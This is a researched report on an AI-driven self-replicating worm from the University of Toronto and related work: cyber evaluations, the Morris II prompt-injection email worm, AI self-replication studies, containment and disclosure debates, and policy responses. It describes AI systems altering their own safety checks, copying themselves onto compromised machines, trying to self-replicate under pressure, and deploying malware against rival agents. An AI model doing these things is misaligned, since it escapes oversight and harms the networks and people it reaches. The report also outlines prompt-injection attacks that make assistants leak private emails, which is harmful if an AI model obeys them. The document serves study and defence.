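Several tests in 2026 put stronger AI models against simulated company networks, some without defenders. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports on a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in three of ten attempts. The simulated network had four separate parts, so dividing a network was not enough to stop a strong model when there was a vulnerable path through it. But the network had no active defenders, the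 model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and AISI said it could not be sure the model would succeed against a well-defended system.

Another model later completed the same attack in six of ten attempts, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. AISI still said its evidence did not establish how well models would perform against defended company systems.

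Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells security services, included defences in its test. *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), its report, scored models on how far they could get through a company-style network, ending with control of the system that manages everyone's accounts. Only Claude Mythos gained that control. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking* explains that the firm took its scores from traffic records, security logs and intrusion sensors, so even the successful attack left evidence a defender could have used. The models worked without a harness, and as the headline indicates, adding a cheap one changed the ranking. The result is therefore weak evidence of which models would be most dangerous in an attacker's hands.

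The most direct evidence on active defence comes from *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026), which tested an AI attacker on simulated networks with and without AI defenders. On two networks, one with six hosts and one with 30, the attacker captured every target when there were no defenders and none against the most effective defence. In a military exercise, defence reduced the number of hosts captured from all 16 to none. Defence was less effective in a company exercise, where it slowed the attacker by a factor of three and reduced the number of hosts captured from 11 of 13 to about six.

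Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also tried defending with a smaller model that a company could run on its own computers. In the company exercise, it detected the attacker ten times faster than the larger model had, but it failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 hosts, the same number as with no defence. As in the Toronto accident, the passwords mattered more than the speed of detection.

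These results are encouraging for defenders, with some reservations. Several of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, a security company. One of their defensive strategies gave a single agent full control of every machine, which many companies would hesitate to allow because a mistaken change could disrupt their business. The attacker also didn't leave independent copies of itself behind, as a worm would, so the defenders did not face the clean-up problem that the Toronto team had.

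### How far the models have moved

The Toronto worm used an open-weight model from 2025, and such models have improved a great deal since. In October 2026, the research group Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight models* that the best of them trailed the best closed models by six to seven months in cybersecurity. It based this estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai at first gave only selected security partners access to the model, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported in August.

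Other estimates are similar. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put two earlier open-weight models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.2, four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for models released during most of 2025. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI models, judged GLM-5.2 similar in hacking ability to Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

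Models that stay a fixed time behind the leaders still improve rapidly, because the leaders do. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* covers a Lyptus Research study that measured hacking tasks by how long a human would need to complete them. Since 2024, the length of the tasks AI models could complete had doubled every 5.7 months, which more than quadruples it each year. At that rate, a model six to seven months behind could handle tasks a little under half as long as the leaders could.

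Like the Toronto worm, GLM-5.3 is better at finding weaknesses than at exploiting them. It scored 84.5% on a test of finding known flaws, compared with 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. On a test of building working attacks, it scored 54.4%, compared with 78.0% for Mythos 5. It can still build serious attacks. Epoch AI used it to turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the updates, for about $1,000 each.

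The leading open-weight models are generally much too large for a single GPU, so a worm could not simply swap one in. But Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU were a year or less behind the best models. If that also holds for hacking, the same harness with a newer small model would probably break into more of FakeCorp than the original worm did. None of these measurements show how well such a worm would avoid detection.

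Attackers are already experimenting with AI agents. Axios reported in the same article that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

### What defenders gain

Defenders can use the same models, often with better information than an attacker. AISI's engineers could give their models the platform's source code as well as an ordinary user's access. One model found a five-step route to other users' data for less than £150, and the whole two-week project used less than £1,000 of model time. The engineers then closed the route.

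The version of ARTEMIS that beat nine professionals cost $59 an hour, about as much as a human tester. A version costing $18 an hour beat half of them. Both can work through the night and examine several machines at once.

Open-weight models particularly appeal to defenders because a company can run one on its own computers without sharing its security logs. Two evaluations found GLM-5.2 about as good as leading American models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). Z.ai has published a register of 2,436 vulnerabilities across 269 open-source projects, giving maintainers a chance to fix them.

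People who can judge the results are scarce. Asking a model to review the source code was AISI's cheapest method to set up, but it took the most staff time. It produced the most warnings labelled serious, many of which were exaggerated or described flaws that nobody could exploit in practice. Only the most experienced engineers could reliably tell which ones mattered. Companies whose networks look most like FakeCorp, with old machines and reused passwords, are probably the least likely to employ such engineers.

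## How it differs from the Morris II worm and other self-replicating AI

Two groups had already announced related firsts when the University of Toronto claimed the first adaptive worm powered by publicly available AI. In March 2024, three researchers presented a worm that spread between AI email assistants. On 7 May 2026, less than four weeks before the Toronto preprint, Palisade Research reported that AI models had broken into computers and copied themselves there.

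### The worm of 1988

Worms that combine several methods and exploit reused passwords date back to November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released his. It disabled about a tenth of the internet of the time, according to Dark Reading's *Zero-Click GenAI Worm Spreads Malware, Poisoning Models*. The worm entered Unix machines through flaws in a mail program and in finger, a program that gave out information about users. It also guessed passwords, then tried them on other machines where the same person had an account.

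Morris, however, had to prepare each method in advance. His attack on finger contained code only for VAX computers. On Sun computers, which ran similar software, it crashed the program without getting in, and the worm could not diagnose the failure and write a Sun version. The Toronto worm could attempt such repairs, though it often failed.

### A worm made of text

In *Here Comes The AI Worm*, Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) named their worm Morris II because Cornell students had developed both it and the original Morris worm. Morris II is a piece of text inside an email, and it needs no flaw in the recipient's computer. It uses prompt injection, which means planting instructions in the material a language model is working on. This works because the model cannot reliably separate that material from the instructions it should follow.

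The worm's text contains instructions for an AI email assistant to copy the text into the next message it writes and to do something harmful, such as adding private details from other emails. If the recipient uses a similar assistant, the process can repeat without anyone clicking on anything.

Many assistants look up relevant old emails before writing a new one, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. One version of Morris II stays among the stored emails and takes effect only when the assistant retrieves it. Another version, hidden in an image, makes the assistant forward it immediately.

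Cohen and colleagues first tried the worm on their own emails with three AI models. For a larger test, they used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of Enron, the energy company whose internal emails became public after it collapsed. They built their own email assistant to avoid releasing a worm into a real email service. When the assistant could consult 20 stored emails, it retrieved the worm, repeated it exactly and leaked private information about 20% of the time while writing replies or expanding drafts. At that rate, the worm would reach a new assistant about once in every five emails.

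That rate would probably be lower in practice. Each test mailbox held only 101 emails, so the 20 that the assistant consulted were about a fifth of the total. In a mailbox with thousands of messages, the worm would have to outrank far more of them to be among those 20. Retrieval also depended heavily on the email's opening words. When the assistant consulted 70% of the mailbox, it retrieved the worm 77% of the time if the email opened with a description of Enron, but only 20% of the time if it opened with a general greeting.

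In a chain of simulated emails in which the assistant always retrieved Morris II, the worm's success rate stayed above 90% for the first 11 hops. It then fell to between 40% and 80% by the twentieth, depending on how many other emails the assistant was reading. This version of the worm couldn't choose its next victim. It travelled in emails people were already sending, and any private details it collected went to the recipients of those emails rather than to the attacker.

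Cohen and colleagues also proposed a defence, the Virtual Donkey, which compares the model's input with its output and blocks the worm when the two are suspiciously alike. It caught every worm in their tests and wrongly flagged 1.5% of ordinary messages, or about three a day for an assistant handling 200 messages a day. The check could have trouble with a worm that rewords itself, since the researchers acknowledge that an altered copy can still work. A version of the study appeared in 2025 at ACM CCS, a major computer-security conference, under a longer title that emphasises prevention.

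### Why one defence does not fit both

Guan and colleagues call Morris II "RAGworm" and describe it as a precursor in which the language model is mainly the environment or target of the attack. In their own worm, the model carries out the attack.

| | Morris II | Toronto worm |
|---|---|---|
| What it copies | A piece of text | Its program and, on suitable machines, its language model |
| What it infects | An AI assistant's stored emails | Servers, office computers and small devices |
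| Role of the AI | The victim's assistant repeats the text | The worm's own model chooses attacks and often writes them |
| Whose computing power it uses | The service that already runs the assistant | Captured GPUs by design; the team's GPUs in the main runs |
| How researchers tested it | 2,000 Enron emails and a purpose-built assistant | 15 week-long runs on 33 virtual machines |
| What can stop it | Blocking repeated text; checking emails before they go out | Repairing weaknesses, unique passwords, segmentation, disconnecting infected machines |

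The Virtual Donkey filter would do nothing against the Toronto worm, because the worm does not spread through email assistants. The attacker controls the worm's model and has no reason to install a filter on it.

Patches and segmentation would do little against Morris II. It could spread between fully updated computers because the assistant is working as designed when it reads emails and writes new ones, and email is supposed to pass between the separate parts of a company's network. But every copy of Morris II has to pass through the model behind the assistant, so the company running that model could block it for all its customers at once, which no company could do with the Toronto worm.

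Some attacks have features of both. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) uses "promptware" for attacks in which text given to an AI system acts as malware. It divides these attacks into stages, such as gaining extra permissions, scouting the system and establishing persistence. Self-spreading attacks covered more stages than any other kind, and two of the three examined completed five, though three is a very small sample. One of them, AgentHopper, used shared code repositories to spread between AI coding assistants.

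In other demonstrations covered by the same paper, planted text led an AI agent to run code that installed ordinary remote-control malware on the computer. An attack can begin like Morris II and continue as a conventional break-in. A text filter might stop the planted text, but once the malware was installed, the owner would need the same defences as against any other intruder. Giving an agent access to fewer files and accounts would limit the damage in either case.

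Research on text-based worms has since moved from email to AI agents more generally. In March 2026, a study called ClawWorm described attacks that spread among agents, and *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) followed in May with worms that cross from one agent platform to another. These agents can often run programs, so infecting one could do more damage than infecting an assistant that only writes emails.

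### AI systems that copy themselves

Researchers have separately studied whether an AI system can set up a working copy of itself on another computer. AI safety researchers worry about this ability because it might make an AI hard to shut down. Most of the early tests did not require the AI to break into the other computer.

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai reported that two openly available models could copy themselves in 50% and 90% of trials. *Have frontier AI systems surpassed the self-replicating red line?*, a critique of that work, pointed to statistical gaps and noted that the copies ran on a separate file system. Later, in 2025, Pan and colleagues at the same university reported a 70% success rate for a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. The agent had direct access to the place where it put the copy, so the study showed that small models could copy a model but did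 not test whether they could take over a machine.

The AI Security Institute's RepliBench, also from 2025, divides self-replication into four parts: obtaining computing power, obtaining a model's parameters, starting a copy elsewhere and keeping it running. The institute tested seven leading models and found that none could yet do all four. The models were good at obtaining computing power and worse at starting copies and keeping them running. The institute cautioned that a model able to do each part might still fail to carry out the whole process.

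The best-performing model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries on 15 of the 20 kinds of task. That standard is lenient, because a model with only a 7% chance of success on each try can meet it.

Palisade Research put the break-in and the copying together. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, told an agent to break into a web server, find login details there and use them to install a model with its harness. They counted a run as successful if the new copy of the model answered questions. These were some of their results on the first target, leaving out runs in which the model refused the task:

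| Model directing the attack | Runs | Gained administrator control | Produced a working copy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3.5-35B | 25 | 36% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 31 | 81% | 13% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 48 | 58% | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 47 | 64% | 19% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 36 | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 | 100% | 16% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36 | 97% | 81% |

The Qwen models are open-weight and copied themselves. Anthropic does not release the Claude models' parameters, so those models installed a copy of Qwen3.5-122B instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well a leading model can install another model on a machine it has broken into. Air and colleagues included the closed models to indicate what open-weight models may soon be able to do.

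For many of these models, copying was harder than breaking in. Opus 4 took control of the server in all 36 runs but produced only two working copies. The Toronto worm had a mostly prewritten copying procedure, and breaking in was the harder step.

The two teams got similar results where they tested the same step. After gaining control, Qwen3.6-27B got a copy of itself working in 16 of 28 cases, or 57%, compared with 69% in the Toronto team's separate installation test. With so few attempts, the difference could be due to chance.

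Palisade also ran a chain across four rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India. Starting from one instruction, Qwen3.6-27B broke into the second machine and installed itself there. That copy took over the third machine, and the next copy took over the fourth. Each break-in used a different kind of flaw, and the whole chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes. The Toronto team never ran this full sequence.

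Palisade's targets were much easier, though. The agent knew each target's address, and each target had one simple flaw, no defences, and login details stored where the agent could find them. If every break-in and copy had the 33% success rate seen on the first target, a chain of three would work about once in 27 tries. If each copy made only one such attempt, it would produce a third of a new copy on average, and the worm would soon die out. To keep spreading, the copies would need more targets or more attempts, and the Toronto worm had both. Air and colleagues think finding reachable, vulnerable machines with suitable GPUs is probably the main obstacle outside the laboratory, but they did not test this.

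Live Science covered this study in *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*. Casanova-Mazet, an expert quoted in the article, said that "what is genuinely new is the trajectory", pointing to the rise from 6% to 81% for Anthropic's models within a year. Most of that rise came between Opus 4.5 in November 2025 and Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The rise is striking, but it was measured on one easy target and doesn't show how quickly models are improving against difficult ones.

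In both Palisade's study and the Toronto one, people told the AI to spread. According to Air and colleagues, AISI saw no model try to replicate on its own initiative in its evaluations, even as success on its self-replication tests rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. But a 2025 study found that more than half of the models tested tried to copy themselves when put under pressure in a simulated workplace.

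SecurityWeek's *Conflicting Test Goals Pushed Claude Agents to Deploy Self-Replicating Malware* describes a related result that Anthropic reported in August 2026. Researchers gave three instances of one Claude model competing goals for the same piece of software, and the agents used self-replicating malware against one another. The result is relevant to how AI agents behave under conflicting instructions, but it is not evidence of an adaptive worm, because an agent can write a conventional worm that spreads by a fixed method without using AI.

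### Who was first?

Taken literally, the University of Toronto's claim is wrong. Palisade had already shown a publicly available model copying itself from machine to machine and choosing a different attack for each. That meets the ordinary definition of a worm that adapts as it spreads, even though it spread in a single line of three copies, with each copy producing the next.

Palisade's chain had already combined AI-generated attacks, self-copying and running on captured machines, so Guan and colleagues' claim to be the first to combine them is also doubtful. The Toronto paper's review of earlier research covers Morris II, Pan's study and RepliBench, but not Palisade's paper.

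The omission may be due to timing, since the two teams were evidently working at about the same time. A note in the Toronto paper's reference list shows that the team was consulting sources by 29 January 2026, so the project was under way months before Palisade published. The test network included a flaw that became public only in May, so the final runs took place in May or later.

The Toronto team appears to have been the first to show an AI-driven worm finding its own targets and multiplying through a varied network of dozens of machines. The team repeated the test 15 times, which gives a far better idea of how reliably such a worm spreads than one successful chain does. The worm had to deal with different operating systems, stolen passwords and configuration mistakes, whereas Palisade tested four kinds of flaw in simple web applications.

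Others had already shown that AI could break into machines, copy models and pass an attack along, so Cheek was right to call the worm a confirmation and not a breakthrough as far as those separate abilities go. But the earlier work had not shown that the copies would succeed often enough, against enough different machines, for their number to keep growing.

### AI and worms in real attacks

Criminals and spies already use both self-spreading malware and AI, but the best-known cases mostly involve only one or the other. In September 2025, a worm called Shai-Hulud spread through npm, a public library of software components. It stole developers' login tokens and used them to publish infected versions of their packages. It didn't need a language model because the same method worked on one developer after another.

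Other malware calls an AI service for help with a particular task. Ukraine's government computer emergency team reported one example, LameHug, in July 2025. It sent requests that its developers had written in advance to a Qwen model hosted online, then ran the commands the model returned to collect information from the victim's computer. LameHug did not spread by itself, and it would have lost its ability to get commands from the model if the hosting company had blocked its requests.

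AI has had a larger role in attacks that people directed. Guan and colleagues cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in 2025, in which Claude Code did 80% to 90% of the work. It scouted networks, wrote attacks and collected passwords, while people stepped in at four to six important decisions per campaign. Claude Code's role was much closer to how the Toronto worm chooses attacks, but it did not install copies of itself on the victims' machines to continue the campaign.

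PROMPTFLUX, which Google described in November 2025, came closer to combining AI with self-replication. It used Google's Gemini model to rewrite its code so that antivirus software would not recognise it, but it always tried to spread the same way, by copying itself to removable drives and shared folders. Google judged that it was still in development and could not yet break into a victim's network.

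None of these cases combines self-spreading with a model that works out how to attack each new machine. No such worm was widely known to have appeared in a real attack by early December 2026. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, which reviewed evidence up to 5 August, lists worms in software packages and break-ins by AI agents as separate events. Its focus was a more elaborate attack involving hidden instructions planted in advance, so it doesn't rule out a simpler AI worm. In October, Zhou and Freeman still described small self-copying models as a future possibility.

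Investigators might not immediately recognise the first real case. If they examined only an infected camera or office computer that sent its queries elsewhere, they could easily mistake the worm for ordinary malware that a person was controlling remotely.

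## What was withheld, and whether publishing was right

The Toronto team wanted to publish enough about its worm to convince other researchers without helping anyone build one. Some critics thought the team had revealed too much, while others complained that they could not check the work.

### What the team kept back

Guan and colleagues published the results for each host, the weaknesses they had planted, and an outline of the worm's design and containment. They removed most details of the harness. For example, they describe five of the steps in which the harness prompted the model and say they cut the others.

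| Material | Who could see it in June 2026 | What the team promised |
|---|---|---|
| Paper and results for each host | Anyone | Peer review, already under way |
| Containment methods | Anyone, in outline | Public documentation |
| FakeCorp, the test network | The team | Open-source release "upon publication" |
| Worm's code, settings and experimental data | The team | Access for vetted researchers |
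| Name of the model | The team | No public release |

By early December 2026, there was no public sign of a peer-reviewed version, an open copy of FakeCorp or an outside researcher with access to the worm. The team may not be late in releasing FakeCorp, since "upon publication" could mean in a journal or at a conference, and peer review often takes more than six months.

iTnews' *Researchers build self-replicating AI worm with BYO LLM* reported that the university had established a process for vetting researchers who want access to the withheld material, but on 23 June the lab's website still described the team and the university as working on it. Researchers would have to pass the vetting and sign a usage agreement. The team has not said publicly who would qualify.

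### Before the release

Guan and colleagues sought guidance from several university offices before publishing. They also told university officials how sensitive the experiments were, so the university could help protect the lab's equipment from intruders. Anyone who stole the code would have had everything the team later cut from the paper.

The team also told several Canadian government bodies about the threat. On the lab's website, it describes them only as national science, security and defence bodies. According to the paper, these conversations influenced both the containment and the decisions about publication, so at least some took place while the project was still running. The team says it asked for advice, but does not say that any authority approved the release. It invited other governments to get in touch, but does not mention warning any of them beforehand.

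The researchers then edited the manuscript, weighing how much each detail would help an attacker against how much other researchers needed it to understand the threat. Four people, including David Lie, gave feedback on it. The New York Times article in The Star says Lie "reviewed the paper", which readers could mistake for formal peer review.

The final runs began no earlier than May and took a week, so the release on 2 June came less than four weeks after the final results. Nicolas Papernot said in the University of Toronto's announcement that he felt compelled to go public as early as possible.

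Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually tell its maker first and the public later, so that the maker has time to write a patch. *The Offense Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) traces the term "responsible disclosure" to this practice. The Toronto team also told the authorities before the public, but no single organisation could have fixed the problem in the meantime. A longer delay would therefore have achieved less than for an ordinary flaw, although the team could have used the time to develop countermeasures and publish them with the warning.

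### Keeping the worm in the laboratory

The worm could change any software on a machine it controlled, so Guan and colleagues put the important limits out of its reach. The worm ran only inside virtual machines, and the physical servers hosting them contained it by blocking outgoing traffic by default and supplying stored copies of software instead of a real internet connection. Further barriers cut off the servers themselves, and a separate check prevented anyone from accidentally starting the worm outside the test environment.

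The worm sometimes altered its own safety checks without any instruction to do so, but the outer containment held.

The containment also held when the researchers made a mistake. The copy they missed in the excluded run spread again, but only inside the test network, because the outer barriers did not depend on anyone noticing the error.

But this was not a severe test of the barriers, because the team had not told the worm to escape and its small model often failed against much easier targets. The barriers are also software, which a stronger model might be able to break. ReversingLabs, a security company, notes that OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that a model it was evaluating before release had found and exploited a zero-day in Artifactory, a product for storing and distributing software packages. Guan and colleagues say that their precautions were sufficient for this project but that future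 experiments will need additional layers.

### Would someone else have built it anyway?

The team's main argument for publishing is that silence would not have kept the idea from attackers. On the lab's website, Guan and colleagues write that similar research is "likely underway elsewhere", including by criminals and state hackers, and that keeping quiet "would be unethical". Papernot was more definite in the university's announcement, saying it is well understood that such efforts are under way behind closed doors. Neither statement includes evidence that a particular group was building an adaptive worm.

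Some indirect evidence comes from a May 2026 Google report, recounted by The Hacker News, about a criminal group that was planning a mass attack. Google had high confidence that the group had used AI to help develop its exploit for a zero-day vulnerability, the first such case Google knew of. This shows that criminals were already using AI to prepare large attacks, but not that they were building a worm that could reason on its own.

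Palisade Research, the Toronto team and Anthropic published related results within about five months, so other researchers could probably have reached them too.

But this also makes the Toronto warning less valuable, because defenders would have heard much of it from Palisade. The Toronto paper did add measurements of how often a small, free model succeeds across a varied network.

On Hacker News, a programmers' forum separate from the publication The Hacker News, one reader asked whether anyone had doubted that such a worm was possible. Another replied that "there's a difference between speculation and measurement", and that some people would otherwise argue that open models were too weak or slow. That had been a common view among experts, so the measurements gave defenders evidence they had lacked.

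Bob Hutchins called some of the publicity misleading but defended the research. He told Live Science that studying a real threat in a controlled environment, before malicious people build it elsewhere, is "precisely what academia should perform".

### What attackers could learn

A criminal group wondering whether to spend months on an AI worm can now read that a small, free model is good enough, that the harness needs most of the work, and that a simple agent failed. The team could not have withheld this without withholding the finding itself.

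A skilled group could also work out much of what the team withheld. Newer models may need less help from a harness, and Jamieson O'Reilly, the security tester, told Goldman that AI is steadily reducing the expertise such work requires. The redactions therefore only delay attackers, and the team doesn't estimate for how long.

Withholding the code was still worthwhile, because anyone who wants a Toronto worm has to build it. SecurityWeek's *TeamPCP Ups the Game, Releases Shai-Hulud Worm's Source Code* describes a criminal group that did the opposite with its own worm, which spreads through software packages. In May 2026, the group posted the worm's code with detailed instructions and offered rewards for using it in attacks. The hosting site GitHub removed the code, but other copies had already appeared, so attackers can still start from it.

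The harshest published criticism also comes from the Hacker News discussion, where an anonymous commenter argued that the threat was too obviously possible to need demonstrating and that the team had "published only the obvious and dangerous part". The first complaint weakens the second, because publishing an obvious idea tells attackers little. The commenter also claimed to have done similar things with "a couple of prompts" and some reference documents, which is hard to reconcile with the team's experience that a simple agent failed quickly.

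The same commenter argued more convincingly that the team could have run the test twice, with and without an AI defender on the network, to give defenders something they could use. Another commenter replied that the alternative to such research was to let someone else work it out in secret, leaving everyone to scramble for a defence during the attack. That is a good reason to warn people, but it doesn't explain why the team didn't test defences too.

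Publishing the finding was probably right, mainly because Palisade had already revealed the basic idea and the Toronto team withheld the parts that would save an attacker the most work. The benefit to defenders is less certain. So far they have a description of the worm and some general advice, but no code to study or test network for trying out their defences.

### Can anyone check the result?

The team restricted its experimental data as well as its code, so outsiders can find errors in the paper, such as its conflicting counts of attempts, but cannot always resolve them. Detailed logs might help an attacker, but a plain list of attempts and outcomes would help very little, and the team could release one without waiting for the vetting process.

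The team had less reason to withhold the model's name than to withhold the harness. The team itself credits the harness for the result, and an attacker could try several models, including newer and better ones. Without the name, other researchers can't tell whether the result depended on this model.

Palisade and Anthropic both named the models in their studies, which makes their results easier to check but is no substitute for checking them. In *AI worms could spread across your smart devices, Anthropic warns*, Arntz (2026) quotes Varun Chandrasekaran, an assistant professor at the University of Illinois, on the October study. He said its results were consistent with related research but cautioned that nobody had independently verified them.

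Another Hacker News commenter asked why the worm needed a language model, since a program that tried every known flaw on each machine might do about as well. The commenter suspected the team considered the answer too dangerous to release. A simpler explanation is that the team did not run the comparison, which does not appear among the paper's main results. Someone replied that security software would detect such a crude program. That may be true in a real company, but FakeCorp had no security software, so it is still unclear whether the crude program would have done as well there.

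With an open copy of the FakeCorp test network, outsiders could release a conventional worm in it, or add defences and test their own AI agents against them, without seeing the Toronto worm's code. The network could therefore be more useful to most researchers than the code, and it would be much less dangerous to share.

*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) describes how the security community has for decades rejected the idea that hiding how a system works protects it from attack. The Toronto team is hiding a weapon rather than the workings of a defence, but in both cases secrecy means that fewer people can look for mistakes.

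Papernot makes a similar argument about AI companies in *U of T researcher calls for independent testing of powerful AI models*, an interview the university published in September 2026. He complained that the public is "relying on trust instead of proof" when companies describe their systems. He said cryptography could let companies prove claims about their systems without revealing trade secrets, but is still too expensive to use widely. Until outsiders get access to the worm or its data, readers have to trust his team in much the same way. A university lab has less reason than a company to exaggerate a product's safety, but it can still make mistakes.

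### Rules for the next experiment

Guan and colleagues found that existing university procedures did not cover research of this kind, and new ones had to be designed along the way. They propose that researchers agree on common standards in three areas:

- **Containment:** independent experts would review a project's containment separately from its scientific results. There would be minimum requirements for isolating the network, monitoring the experiment and shutting it down.
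- **Redaction:** shared criteria would help researchers decide which details to leave out of a paper.
- **Access:** vetted researchers could study the withheld material under agreed conditions.

A containment review is meant to prevent an escape, so it would have to take place before anyone starts the worm. The team wrote its ethics statement along the lines that security conferences such as USENIX Security recommend, but reviewers read such statements after the experiments are over.

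The team suggests borrowing biosecurity's procedures for reviewing research that could do both good and harm. Commenters on Hacker News and the newsletter Import AI also drew a parallel with biology, but more critically. They compared the project to gain-of-function research, in which biologists give viruses or other organisms new abilities in order to study them. One Hacker News commenter added that biology laboratories have well-established protocols against leaks, while computing has little beyond disconnecting machines from the network.

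The comparison is fair on the risk of escape, and it supports the team's call for standards. However, an escaped copy of this prototype would have needed a connection to a suitable GPU to choose its next move, whereas a virus needs only a host. On the other hand, a thief could copy the worm's code perfectly and send it anywhere in seconds, so a standard for AI worms would have to cover stolen files as well as escapes.

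The proposal had not visibly led to a common standard by early December 2026. In his September interview, Papernot argued that universities should test powerful AI systems in contained environments and report what they find. Some of those systems would be much better at escaping containment than the small model in his worm, so universities would need to agree on containment rules before they started.

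## What companies and governments did in response

Security companies and analysts responded to the Toronto worm mostly with advice, and several of them sell what they recommended. Governments also issued advice and took some action in the following months, but much of that had other causes, mainly the hacking ability of the newest commercial models.

### Advice from companies that sell it

Forrester sells research and consulting, and its article on the worm ends by inviting clients to book a session. Much of the article's advice concerns AI agents that a company runs itself. Forrester tells companies to list every agent, record which tools and data each can use, and remove any they cannot monitor. The list would not include a criminal's worm, but staff who know what AI software should be running are more likely to notice a model that shouldn't be there.

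Forrester also points out that patching fails on old systems, and recommends virtual patching, in which a separate filter blocks attacks on a known flaw before they reach the machine. That might have protected some hosts in FakeCorp, but it wouldn't prevent attacks that use a reused password. The article wrongly gives 2,520 hours, the total for all 15 runs, as the average time the worm took, and it repeats the mistaken 73.8%.

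ReversingLabs recommends binary analysis, a service it sells that checks finished software for vulnerable or hidden code. The method suits worms like Shai-Hulud, which spread inside software packages, but is less suited to the Toronto worm. Of the 33 hosts in FakeCorp, 18 had only misconfigurations or faults in custom software, and a scan of purchased programs would miss most of those.

Igor Lasic, a senior vice president at ReversingLabs, expects attackers to look for poorly protected machines that already run language models. He advises companies to isolate those machines and give them as little network access as possible. The worm needs at least one GPU host to keep working, so it makes sense to protect these machines first.

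The same article quotes Nico Popp of the investment firm Crosspoint Capital Partners, who thinks defenders will need AI agents that act quickly and call in a person only in extreme cases. Companies have reason to be careful about how much control they give these agents, because one AI defender in the tests by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues locked itself out of the network.

In October, the antivirus company Malwarebytes published advice for households under a headline about AI worms. The article discussed Anthropic's study of self-copying models, not the Toronto worm. It recommended installing updates, buying devices from manufacturers that keep providing updates, and avoiding unofficial app stores. None of these steps requires a Malwarebytes product.

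### What governments did, and why

Some Canadian government bodies knew about the worm before publication, as Sagan reported in *U of T researchers use free AI models to create dangerous cyberattack* (2026). On 24 June, three weeks after the preprint appeared, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security (2026) urged organisations across the country to strengthen their defences.

The Centre did not mention the worm. It was following up a joint statement on frontier AI (the most capable models) by the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States. The agencies said these models could cut the time defenders have to respond from days or weeks to hours.

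The Centre advised organisations to install patches promptly, separate their key systems, collect their logs in one place and deal with machines that no longer get updates. These steps would also hinder the Toronto worm, but they are standard precautions against many kinds of attack, so the advice is not evidence that the worm influenced it.

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Careful adoption of agentic AI* (2026) is dated July, but it is the Canadian version of joint guidance that predates the worm. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, had covered that guidance by 1 May. The agencies wanted companies to give each of their AI agents a verified identity and short-lived login details, and to require human approval for high-impact actions. An attacker would ignore these rules, but login details that soon expire are less useful to a worm that collects them.

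Later in the year, Canada's national AI safety institute published guidance on containing AI agents, written by researchers from the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, two of the institutions behind the worm. According to the University of Toronto's *U of T and Vector researchers develop guidance on AI agent containment*, the guidance aims to keep agents from causing harm beyond their intended tasks. A criminal's worm would be intended to break into machines, so the guidance is more relevant to a laboratory that wants to study one safely.

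The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a website that tracks AI incidents in the news. Its entry, *Researchers Demonstrate Adaptive AI-Powered Computer Worm Threat*, classes the worm as a hazard (an event that could plausibly lead to harm) because it had not yet harmed anyone. An AI system wrote the entry, including the reasons for the classification, and a notice on the page warns readers not to report it as the official view of the OECD or its members.

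The US government took stronger action in June 2026, but against a commercial model. Anthropic had released Fable, a version of Claude Mythos with strong safeguards against hacking. It suspended Fable for all users after a US export-control directive (Halstead and Righetti, *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, 2026). The restricted releases of Mythos and GPT-5.4-Cyber were not a response to the worm either, since Gizmodo's first article about the worm already described them.

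Papernot called for three further measures in an October interview with the news agency AFP, which eNCA published as *Why AI makes computer worms harder to stop* (2026). He said developers should first test new models without an internet connection, an international body should set standards for training and containing models, and reporting of security incidents should be mandatory. He argued that researchers currently learn only what AI developers choose to release, which slows work on countermeasures.

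He had also signed an open letter to policymakers, possibly the one covered in The Canadian Press' *More damaging AI hacking incidents to come unless changes are made* (2026). In that letter, an international group of scientists called for better containment because several organisations had disclosed that their models had got past security measures. ReversingLabs describes one such disclosure. The UK's AI Security Institute reported 19 cases of agents taking unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during cyber tests, though none of the serious attempts succeeded.

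Papernot's recommendations are mainly for AI developers. Following them could prevent laboratory accidents and give researchers earlier notice of new threats, but it would not stop someone who has already downloaded a model.

### Why the usual controls don't work on a downloaded model

A company that hosts a model can monitor its customers' requests, limit how many each account sends, and close accounts. It can also withdraw the model from everyone, as Anthropic did with Fable.

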